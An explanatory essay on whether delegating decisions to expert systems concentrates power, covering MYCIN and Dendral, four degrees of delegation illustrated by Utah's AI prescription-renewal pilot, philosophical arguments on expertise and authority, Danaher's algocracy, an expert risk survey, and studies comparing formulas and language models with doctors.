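# Is giving decision-making power to expert systems a concern if knowledge is power?

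## What is an expert system, and what does it mean to let one decide?

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist judgements in a field, such as medicine, chemistry or insurance, from a store of knowledge about that field. The first ones came out of Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. In these rule-based systems, people wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and the program applied the rules to each new case. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, held that expert systems perform well mainly because of their knowledge and only secondarily because of their reasoning, a thesis known as the knowledge principle. Many newer programs are learned systems, which get their knowledge by training on data. The best known are the large language models behind today's chatbots.

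A program can judge cases well without having the power to decide them. A hospital might own software that picks antibiotics as well as any consultant and still require a doctor to make the choice. At least one area of medicine has begun to relax that requirement. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which Doctronic, an AI health service, handles requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the pilot as the first state-approved program in the United States to give an AI system a legal role in such medical decisions.

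### Rules, and an engine to apply them

The standard example of a rule-based system is MYCIN, which a group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began in 1972. It advised doctors on bacterial infections, which often have to be treated before the laboratory has identified the organism. The group had first planned a program that would monitor doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about bad ones. As they recall in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they soon saw that a program could not recognize a bad choice without a specialist's knowledge of antibiotics, and that with this knowledge it might as well give advice. An advisory program was also easier to build, because the doctor could type in the facts and nobody had to link three separate Stanford computers.

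A system of this kind has two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. MYCIN's inference engine contains no medical knowledge. Its builders kept the two parts separate so that they could add or correct a rule with little effect on the rest of the system. A typical rule, paraphrased from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, is that if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides, a common gut bacterium.

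A knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist and tried to turn the answers into rules. The engineer was usually a programmer who had learned enough of the field to ask sensible questions. On MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, did much of this work with two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and kept them interested by quickly showing them what their latest rules did in a prototype. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account of the method by the same group, describes a cycle. The specialist states a rule, and the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to see whether any now fail. If any do, the two discuss the problem. The specialist then tries new cases until one reveals a fault, and they start again.

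The 1974 version recorded a specialist's judgment as a number. In one example, the user typed in a rule that if a gram-negative rod grows without oxygen, comes from the blood and seems to have entered through the gut, it is probably bacteroides. The program prompted for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, the user typed 9, and the program stored the rule with a certainty of 0.9. By 1978 the knowledge base held almost 500 rules.

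MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a hypothesis to the facts that would support it, a method called backward chaining, so it did not run through every rule for every patient. Every consultation began with one goal rule, which was roughly that if some organism requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. In the chain that Shortliffe traces in *Details of the Consultation System*, the engine therefore had to establish whether any organism required treatment. Under one rule, an organism that is causing significant disease requires treatment, so the engine next had to establish whether this organism was causing significant disease. Under another, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the engine needed to establish where the sample came from. No rule could supply that, so the question appeared on the doctor's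 screen. If the doctor typed "blood", which is normally sterile, the answer supported each hypothesis back up the chain.

The doctor could also type WHY instead of answering. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, and a second WHY showed why it needed that rule's conclusion. In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, the program ended by listing four probable organisms and recommending one drug, gentamicin, to cover them all, with the dose calculated from his weight.

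### Adding up uncertain evidence

The strengths in the rules (0.6 or 0.9 above) are certainty factors. They run from −1, for certainty that something is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. When two rules both support a conclusion, with strengths x and y, the engine combines them as

x + y(1 − x).

Suppose the rule about stain, shape and oxygen gives bacteroides 0.6, and a separate rule about where the infection entered the body gives it 0.5. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between belief and certainty, and the second closes half of it. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same answer.

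These numbers look like probabilities, but MYCIN's builders gave up interpreting them purely that way, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their later review of the scheme, openly describes its weaknesses. Totals climb quickly, so that five rules at 0.4 each give 0.92. The original method of subtracting the evidence against a hypothesis from the evidence for it had a worse fault. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then one contrary rule at 0.8 cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 at which the engine stopped counting a condition as met. The builders changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave roughly 0.99 with no change to the medical rules. The engine's arithmetic could therefore alter the advice too, even though the knowledge principle suggests that a program's strength lies in its knowledge. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From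 Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended a replacement firmly based on probability theory.

Many certainty factors also combine how likely something is with how bad it would be to miss it, and this matters more for the question of who decides. Under one rule, the system suggests treating burned patients for Pseudomonas but not for several other organisms that can also infect burns. The builders weighted the rule that way because Pseudomonas often kills and resists most common antibiotics. This is sensible medicine, but it is also a choice about which risks to run. A specialist made that choice long before the patient arrived, and a doctor using the system would see it only as a number.

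### Knowledge without a list of rules

*Knowledge Engineering* already mentions an alternative to interviewing specialists, which is to have a program find regularities in recorded cases, such as hospital files. A famous early learned system is older than MYCIN. Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers scored each position on the board with a sum of the form w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which each f measures some feature of the position and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. The program played a great many games, some of them against itself, and adjusted the weights as it went. It began as a poor player and went on to beat a champion, as the philosopher James Moor (1979) recounts in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*

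A large language model also stores what it has learned in weights, but it has billions of them, and training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text. Whatever it has learned about gram-negative rods is spread across those weights, so there is no separate rule for bacteroides that a specialist could find, dispute and correct. MYCIN answered WHY with the rule its engine was applying. A language model asked for its reasons will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer is further output from the same weights and may not match what produced the judgement.

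The Stanford group's definition of an expert system requires expert-level answers, understandable reasoning and room for new knowledge. The requirement for understandable reasoning would exclude many learned systems. A wider definition suits the question of power better, because a rule-based system and a language model can both take in the facts of a case and return the kind of judgement that people would otherwise get from a specialist. In both cases, an institution has to decide what actions may follow from that judgement. The difference in how readable their reasoning is still matters because it affects how well a person can check the system, but it does not give either kind of program a stronger claim to make decisions.

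### The ability to decide and the power to decide

It is not obvious that a computer decides anything. Moor addressed this doubt in his 1979 article by separating two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select something, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and choosing on that basis. A sceptic could grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a coin toss decides who kicks off, but deny that they ever decide in the broad sense.

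Moor's example of a program that makes decisions in the broad sense was Samuel's checkers program, which looks ahead a few moves, scores the resulting positions and uses the scores to pick a move. MYCIN fits that sense at least as well. Shortliffe describes its task as four stages: work out which organisms are causing significant disease, identify them, list the drugs that might help, and select the best. If a junior doctor did that, we would readily say the doctor had made a decision.

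The junior doctor is conscious and the program is not, but Moor argued that awareness isn't essential to deciding, since people make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. This probably won't satisfy everyone, because the distracted driver is still a conscious being. But the question matters little here, because the wrong antibiotic does a patient the same harm whether or not the program that chose it decided in some deeper sense.

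Another objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confused the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people are able to make the decisions that fall to the president of the United States, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, granted by an election under the Constitution. Voters in a sense use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. Moor argued that people can likewise give decision-making power to a computer, and that the computer then decides even though people are using it. He wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control," and warned that saying people merely use computers to decide makes it easy to underrate what computers could do to a society.

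The power to decide is the authority to have one's choice take effect. Specialists rated MYCIN's recommendations about as highly as those of Stanford faculty members, so it had much of the ability to choose well, but it had no power to decide. Its output was text on a terminal, which a doctor could ignore without consequence.

Utah's pilot shows that a system can gain the power to decide without gaining any knowledge. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report. Doctronic could start only because Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive certain laws for companies testing new technology. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper on the pilot, the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional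 conduct against the company as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. The contract made the software no better at judging whether a patient should stay on a drug, but it allowed that judgement to lead to a renewed prescription. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human.

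### Four degrees of delegation

An institution can hand over more or less of this power. It helps to distinguish four degrees, and a good way to tell which one applies is to ask what happens if no clinician does anything. Suppose a woman has used the same blood-pressure tablet for years and is about to run out. A system reviews her record and her answers to a few questions, and its output is to renew the prescription for 90 days.

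If the output is advice, it appears as a suggestion on the doctor's screen. If the doctor never looks at it, the patient gets no tablets, because only the doctor's own order reaches the pharmacy. MYCIN worked this way.

If the output is a default that a person may change, the renewal waits in a queue and goes to the pharmacy at, say, six in the evening unless a doctor has changed or cancelled it by then. The doctor has as much formal say as before, but a renewal the doctor is too busy to review now goes through as if it had been approved.

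If the system's decision is open to override, the prescription renewal goes out at once. A doctor sees it later and can reverse it, but by then the patient may have been taking the tablets for a week. That delay may well do no harm with a stable blood-pressure drug but could matter a lot if the drug has begun to damage her kidneys, so the value of an override depends on how quickly harm occurs.

If it is a decision without override, the renewal goes out and no clinician has the authority or practical means to reverse it. People may still have looser control over the system because they can rewrite it or shut it down, but her renewal stands. Moor thought that giving a computer this much power, extreme as it sounds, could be right in some cases. He imagined computer-driven cars that sharply reduced road deaths except when people took back the wheel.

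Utah's pilot moves between these degrees on a schedule. Under the design described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out. The system only advises in this phase, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the system has decided, and can override its decisions. After that, the system works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. This last stage is close to a decision without override, except that a pharmacist or the patient's regular doctor might notice the renewal and step in. Perrone found disagreement over whether doctors should be able to veto the system.

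How much a system is allowed to decide is separate from how much judgement the task takes. MYCIN tackled a hard diagnostic problem but could only advise. Doctronic's system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, but it is scheduled to eventually act alone. Progress on that schedule has been slow. Physicians were still reviewing every order in July 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests received between January and September, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites.

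In October Utah expanded what it lets a system judge by adding three pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and first prescriptions for acne. The acne system, from Nolla Health, picks a treatment that no doctor has chosen for the patient. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it works under physician oversight, with three stages of review.

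## If knowledge is power, who gains power when a system holds the knowledge?

The saying "knowledge is power" comes from Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, who wrote *ipsa scientia potestas est* ("knowledge itself is power") in 1597. The line appears in a short religious piece on heresies, where he criticised people who thought God's knowledge reached further than God's power. He meant that God's knowing is already part of God's power. In *Novum Organum* (1620) he applied the idea to people, arguing that human knowledge and human power come to the same thing because someone who doesn't know the cause of an effect can't produce it.

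Feigenbaum's knowledge principle comes from that later version. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) summed up the evidence for the principle with Bacon's slogan and stressed that most of the important knowledge is specific to one field. They used "power" to mean the ability to quickly find an adequate answer among a huge number of possibilities.

One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's main examples was Dendral, a Stanford program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced that to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer reduced it to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry then removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates. Finally, rules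 for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance readings cut more than a million candidates to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that each new rule helps a lot until the program matches an ordinary practitioner, which in many fields takes between 50 and 1,000 rules, and that later rules help less and mostly cover rare cases.

Feigenbaum had more than chemistry in mind, though. The IEEE Computer Society's *Edward A. Feigenbaum* (1995), a short biography, records his remark that "computers that amplify that knowledge will amplify every dimension of power." Those dimensions presumably include a company's power over its customers and a government's power over its citizens, but the Dendral figures provide no evidence about either.

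### Two arguments and three meanings of "power"

People draw opposite lessons from the slogan when they apply it to expert systems. Some take it as a warning, which I will label the argument from power:

1. Knowledge is power.
2. An expert system has more of the relevant knowledge than the people who use it.
3. So the expert system has more power than those people.

Others take it as a recommendation, the argument from competence:

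1. Some decisions in a field are better than others.
2. An expert system knows better than anyone else which decisions those are.
3. Whoever knows best should decide.
4. So the expert system should decide.

Both arguments rely on the ambiguity of the word "power". It can mean performance, in the sense of success at solving problems, as in the Dendral example. It can also mean influence over what people believe and do, or authority, which is a right to decide for others that gives them a reason to comply. One kind of power often exists without the others. A horoscope column may influence thousands of readers with no knowledge behind it, and a judge who misreads the law still has the authority to pass sentence.

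The argument from power is fairly safe if "power" means performance throughout, but it then shows only that the system solves problems better than its users do. The conclusion sounds alarming because it is easy to read "power" there as influence or authority. A system has influence only if people act on its advice. MYCIN, for example, never went into routine use on the wards, however good its advice was.

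People often do act on the output of language models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which these models affected people's political beliefs and choice of words. The paper calls an AI system an epistemic agent if it pursues knowledge-related goals without constant human input and actively shapes the information that people rely on. This definition doesn't require the system to believe anything. A future system that reorganised an archive, for example, could affect which parts of the past people can still find. But this kind of influence seems to depend on reach and trust at least as much as on knowledge, since a confident wrong answer can also change someone's mind.

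Someone has to grant authority, as Utah did for Doctronic's software, or it must have some other basis.

Thomas Ferretti, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a more careful version of the warning in a blog post on the ethics of AI. He argues that knowledge gives people power because it lets them do things they couldn't do before. If those who are already powerful can use AI and others can't, existing imbalances get worse. This argument depends on who has access to the machine, which I think is a better question than whether the machine itself has power.

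The first two premises of the argument from competence are about performance. The third, "Whoever knows best should decide," can be read in two ways. It is plausible as a claim about influence, meaning that people would be wise to follow the best-informed advice. But the conclusion follows only if it is a claim about authority, meaning that the best-informed party has a right to decide. For example, a driver should listen to a passenger who knows the roads better, but that knowledge doesn't give the passenger a right to take the wheel.

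### Does knowing best give a right to decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argued against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Central to the book is the gap between expertise and authority, and he called the step from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher reconstructs an argument for rule by a knowledgeable elite, which Estlund opposed. Its premises are that public decisions have better and worse outcomes by a standard independent of how people reached them, that in any society some group is better than the rest at recognising the better outcomes, and that procedures are more likely to be legitimate if that group has most or all of the say. Estlund could accept that some people know more and still reject the conclusion. On his view,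 people who live under a coercive decision are owed a justification they can understand and could reasonably accept, and "we know better" doesn't meet that standard when reasonable people disagree about who knows better.

Estlund was writing about people, but his objection largely applies to machines too. Suppose a program is better than any inspector at predicting which taxpayers have cheated. Its record gives the tax office a reason to look at its output, but the right to audit someone has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute passed by an elected legislature. Consent can also give a system authority to make decisions. A patient who asks Doctronic for a renewal has chosen to use the service, whereas a taxpayer doesn't choose to be governed by an auditing program. So Estlund's objection is strongest when the state, or anyone else, uses a system to impose decisions on people who can't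 opt out.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Expertise can therefore matter to authority, because it can help people do what they already have reason to do.

Suppose a nurse in a remote clinic sets doses of a blood-thinning drug. She already has reasons to avoid both clots and bleeding. If she would keep more patients in the safe range by following a dosing program than by using her own judgement, then on Raz's account she has good reason to let the program's dose replace her own weighing of those reasons, and she shouldn't count it as just one more consideration. Otherwise she would depart from the program whenever she disagreed with it, and she would lose the benefit of following it unless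 she could tell which disagreements she was right about.

This means a machine can have authority over some people and decisions but not others. The dosing program might have authority over the nurse but not over a blood specialist who does better without it. It might have authority over doses but not over whether a frail patient should take the drug. Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, which leaves room for choices about basic values that no program should make. His test also depends on the reasons of the people subject to the authority. A program that an insurer has tuned to save money could predict illness very well and still fail the test, because patients who followed it would be serving the insurer's reasons and not their own.

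Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, has objected that Raz's test shows only that it would be wise to follow the expert. An investor who ignores a brilliant adviser may be foolish but hasn't violated anyone's right to obedience. I find this convincing for decisions that someone imposes on others, where we still need to answer Estlund's question with something other than the system's record. When a person is free to reject the system's answer, as the nurse may be, Raz's test gives us most of what we need, and it makes little practical difference whether we call the result authority or very good advice.

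### Who holds the power if the machine wants nothing?

A dosing program has no aims, so it can't use power for its own ends. Whether more advanced AI systems could develop aims is a separate dispute. Even if they never do, handing decisions to a system can shift a lot of power from some people to others.

Suppose a group of 20 doctors looks after 10,000 patients and uses a program that estimates each patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years. The program recommends a preventive drug for anyone with a risk of at least 10%. The doctors trust it and have followed nearly all its recommendations for several years. Then the vendor installs an update that lowers the threshold to 8%. The risk estimates stay the same, but over the following months, the 400 patients with risks between 8% and 10% start taking a drug they would not have got otherwise, though no doctor has changed their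 mind. Each doctor sees about 20 extra recommendations spread across 500 patients, and could easily fail to notice.

Like MYCIN's rule about burned patients, the threshold contains a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and here the arithmetic is easy to set out. Let p be a patient's risk. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack, and C the harm and cost of treating someone who wouldn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

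p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

A threshold of 10% therefore implies that B is 9 times as large as C, and a threshold of 8% implies 11.5 times. If the 400 patients have an average risk of 9%, about 36 of them would have a heart attack without the drug, and about 364 would take it without needing it. The vendor has decided that the benefit to the first group justifies giving the drug to the second.

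The change may well be right, perhaps because a new trial found fewer side effects, which would lower C. But the vendor might instead have worried about lawsuits over missed heart attacks, or signed a deal with the drug's manufacturer. The doctor would see the same words on the screen in every case. To get the same result the old way, the vendor would have had to persuade 20 doctors, and some of them would have asked for its reasons.

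Several parties could hold the power in this example. The builder chose what the program predicts and which data it learned from. A program built to predict heart attacks will favour different patients from one built to predict hospital bills. The owner decides who may use it and at what price. Whoever sets the thresholds and updates the program controls what happens to patients close to a threshold, and this needn't be the vendor. The doctors' contract could freeze the version in use. Alternatively, it could let only a committee of doctors and patients set the threshold, and require the vendor to report every change. The vendor would have much less power under the second contract, even though the program would hold the same knowledge under both.

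The way people store knowledge also affects who can own it. A specialist who leaves a hospital takes her expertise with her, and she can refuse to use it for a purpose she dislikes. Once an engineer has turned her knowledge into rules, a company can copy and sell them without asking her again. Feigenbaum founded two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, as the expert-systems business grew. When a system learns from data instead, the people whose records and writing supplied the knowledge may not know they contributed.

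Who gains power also depends on who has a copy of the system. A hospital with its own copy of a rule-based program, or of a language model whose developer has released the weights, can keep running the old version if it dislikes the new one. If the hospital rents a model over the internet, the developer can replace the weights or withdraw the service, and staff may have no practical way to recover what the old version could do.

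### The case that expert systems spread power

Expert systems can also give power to people who lacked it, because specialist knowledge was scarce and badly distributed long before computers. Infectious-disease specialists take many years to train, and small hospitals often have none, whereas a program can run in a thousand clinics at once. With a dosing program, the nurse in the remote clinic can do something she previously had to leave to a distant consultant. Her patients gain too, and a patient with a language model can question a doctor's advice in a way that used to require a friend with medical training. Marchal and colleagues list wider access to specialised knowledge among the main opportunities from these systems. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so their employer stands to supply some of that access, but they also discuss the risks at length, and the point is strong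 regardless of who makes it.

I don't think this conflicts with the threshold example, because expert systems can improve performance widely while concentrating influence. Before the 20 doctors adopted the program, each had a rough threshold, so a patient's treatment depended partly on which doctor they saw. Afterwards, every patient got the same standard, and the weaker doctors probably improved most. But one company could now change the standard for all 10,000 patients at once. If the doctors can see the threshold, change it and switch suppliers, they keep most of the benefit without giving the vendor much control over them. A single supplier with a secret threshold could provide equally good recommendations but would have far more power over the doctors.

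Uniformity can also make treatment fairer. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar whom Danaher discusses, argued that automated decisions can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' hidden biases. Danaher doesn't fully agree, because designers can build bias into the system when they turn a task into code, but he accepts that careful designers might reduce that bias.

### Danaher's worry about algocracy

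The discussion of vendors and thresholds assumes that somebody understands the system well enough to steer it. Danaher worries that this may stop being true. He uses "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do. Officials can keep their jobs under an algocracy, and Danaher explicitly sets aside the idea of computers seizing control of governments.

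Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. Warehouse staff traditionally grouped similar goods together, so that anyone could learn the layout. Under what Amazon calls chaotic storage, software puts each item wherever there is space and then plots a route for the worker collecting it. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way.

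One argument is that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better. On this view, it isn't enough for citizens to know that a tax program picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they don't need every detail.

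Danaher sees three obstacles to the obvious reply, which is to build systems that people can understand. First, companies and governments have legal protections for secrecy and strong interests in keeping those protections. Second, the programmers of systems that learn their own rules may have no clear explanation for a result. Third, each new program interacts with many older ones, so perhaps no one understands the whole system, even if they understand part of it.

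Another reply is that programmers and their employers hold the power, which is close to what I argued above. Danaher answers that the systems may become too complex for this group as well, and that even if they don't, rule by programmers is just another form of rule by those who know best. The second answer seems right to me, but it still matters whether people or systems hold the power. We can regulate or replace a vendor, and it is far from clear what the equivalent would be for interconnected programs that nobody understands.

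*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* raises a related problem when it compares machine learning with older bureaucratic methods of sorting people into categories. The people who run the newer systems "disappear behind an algorithmic curtain". A citizen could at least find the clerk who handled a paper file, but the 400 patients in my example would have trouble discovering that a person had made a choice about them.

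The weakest part of Danaher's argument is probably the requirement of understanding, because human experts often fail it too. He admits that experts may know more than they can put into words, and few patients could follow a committee of cardiologists debating a threshold. So the useful comparison is with the human process that a system replaces, which may be no easier to understand. Understanding a decision is also different from taking part in it. If the vendor published the 8% threshold and its formula, patients could understand the decision and still have no say in it. If an elected health board set a threshold for a score it couldn't explain, voters would have some say in the decision without being able to understand it. Danaher weighs these losses against better and fairer results, and doubts that either resisting such systems or adapting to them will preserve everything that people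 value.

### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare these worries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists took part in up to three rounds on 24 kinds of risk. They estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how severe the harm from each risk within their expertise would be by 2030. Everyone could also pick the three risks that concerned them most.

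Two of the risks directly concern who gains power. Power and resources could become concentrated among groups that own or have access to powerful AI. Humans could also lose agency, either because people delegate key decisions to AI systems or because the systems make decisions that reduce human control.

The experts ranked concentration of power fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47, and second for concern, with 23.5% choosing it. On average, they gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm under current practices, and 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. One reason they gave was that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues connect this with the argument in *Gradual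 Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) that ordinary people have some power today because economies and states need their labour, thinking and consent. As AI replaces these, strikes and votes may become less effective.

One panellist said that companies that rent out computing also have power. They influence which models and checking tools are available, and at what price. Many smaller developers switch on the provider's bias detector and trust it. The panel as a whole gave these companies comparatively little responsibility for AI risks.

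Loss of human agency ranked outside the top five on both measures. This somewhat supports the view that the more urgent problem is some people gaining power over others through AI, but I wouldn't rely heavily on the ranking. The five highest severity scores all fell between 3.44 and 3.49, and a gradual loss of control is hard to express in deaths or dollars over five years. Saeri and colleagues say that their scale may suit security threats better than slow social change. The experts still gave all 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. The answers also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern.

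## When does a better record justify letting a system decide?

The case for letting an expert system decide usually starts with its record, because a system that decides badly has little claim to that power. Moor argued that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question, to be answered by testing. No computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running, but people can't do this either, so this logical limit gives no reason to prefer a human decision maker. A system's competence can also vary from task to task. By 1979 Dendral was an expert on certain families of molecules even by the standard of the best chemists, but it was a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

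### The record and the reasons

Moor looked for two main kinds of evidence: the system's record of correct and incorrect decisions, and the justifications it offers. How much each counts depends on how clear the standard of success is. A horse either wins or loses, so someone who regularly picks winners is good at it even if they can't explain how. But nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so we have to judge the professor by the reasons for individual grades.

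Medicine has both kinds of decision. Doctors can usually find out eventually whether a patient has tuberculosis, but good doctors disagree about whether to treat her before the laboratory results arrive. MYCIN mostly gave advice on the second, fuzzier kind. Moor reported that experts had accepted 75% of its recommendations in a preliminary evaluation, but he put more weight on MYCIN's ability to print its rules, which let a doctor check its competence on the case at hand without knowing its overall record.

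A language model's stated reasons can be good even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer. If a model advises against surgery and cites a trial, the surgeon can read the trial and check whether it supports the advice. But the surgeon can't safely assume that the model will handle the next patient the same way. A learned system therefore needs a longer record to justify letting it decide than a system whose rules people can read.

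Moor also worried about competence that nobody had checked. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. He proposed asking what exactly the computer is good at and how anyone has shown it.

### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were collecting this kind of evidence before expert systems existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, and statistical prediction, which uses a fixed formula or table. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

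William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the comparison between formulas and clinicians with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better in 63 studies, about the same in 65 and clearly worse in 8. Experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. A likely reason for the formulas' advantage is that they give the same facts the same weight every time, whereas a person's judgement shifts with mood, fatigue and the last memorable case.

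The formulas in these studies were often very simple, so a system doesn't need much knowledge to match an expert at some kinds of forecasting. But this result doesn't apply as clearly to diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers studies that compared a diagnostic rule with a doctor's judgement on the same patients. The rules were rarely superior. In no comparison did a rule both miss fewer cases of disease and rule it out in more people, so the choice generally involved a trade-off between missed diagnoses and false alarms, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

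### MYCIN's blinded test

MYCIN's builders had already compared its advice on blood infections with specialists' advice, but the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, with no time limit and any textbooks they wanted. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

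Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them scored 62.5%. The resident scored 45% and the student 30%.

MYCIN led the best specialist by only 2 ratings out of 80, so the test is better evidence that the program was about as good as the specialists than that it beat them. MYCIN was well ahead of the resident, and Yu and colleagues thought it could be most useful to doctors with limited experience of these infections.

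The standard behind the ratings was also fuzzy. For one patient MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the evaluators had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted a second antibiotic and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Yu and colleagues therefore added a clearer test of whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN and the hospital doctors who had treated the patients both passed in all ten cases, but the doctors did so partly by prescribing several broad antibiotics at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough. The test did not count unnecessary drugs or side effects against them.

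### Language models against doctors

Language models now regularly outscore doctors at diagnosis from written information. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared the two, and the model working alone scored higher in every one.

The studies differ in how closely they resemble real care. Groups led by Tu, Saab and Liévin had Google models and primary care doctors hold typed consultations with actors playing patients. Ferber's group rebuilt past emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system, where the model or the doctor had to ask for the relevant information. *Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports several experiments on written cases and one on the records of real emergency patients.

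| Study | Cases | Measure | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 159 scenarios with actors, 20 doctors | Right diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues | Scenarios with actors, skin photographs and heart tracings, 19 doctors | Right diagnosis in top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues | 100 multi-visit scenarios with actors, 21 doctors | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |
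| Ferber and colleagues | 311 rebuilt emergency cases, 10 doctors | Right diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 76 real emergency patients, 2 doctors | Exact or very close diagnosis on arrival | 55.3% for the better doctor | 67.1% |

The doctors worked under some handicaps. Those in the consultations with actors had to type to their patients, which was unfamiliar, and couldn't examine them. Ferber's ten doctors specialised in internal medicine, radiology and blood cancers rather than emergency work. But the models were early by the standards of late 2026. Brodeur's group tested OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

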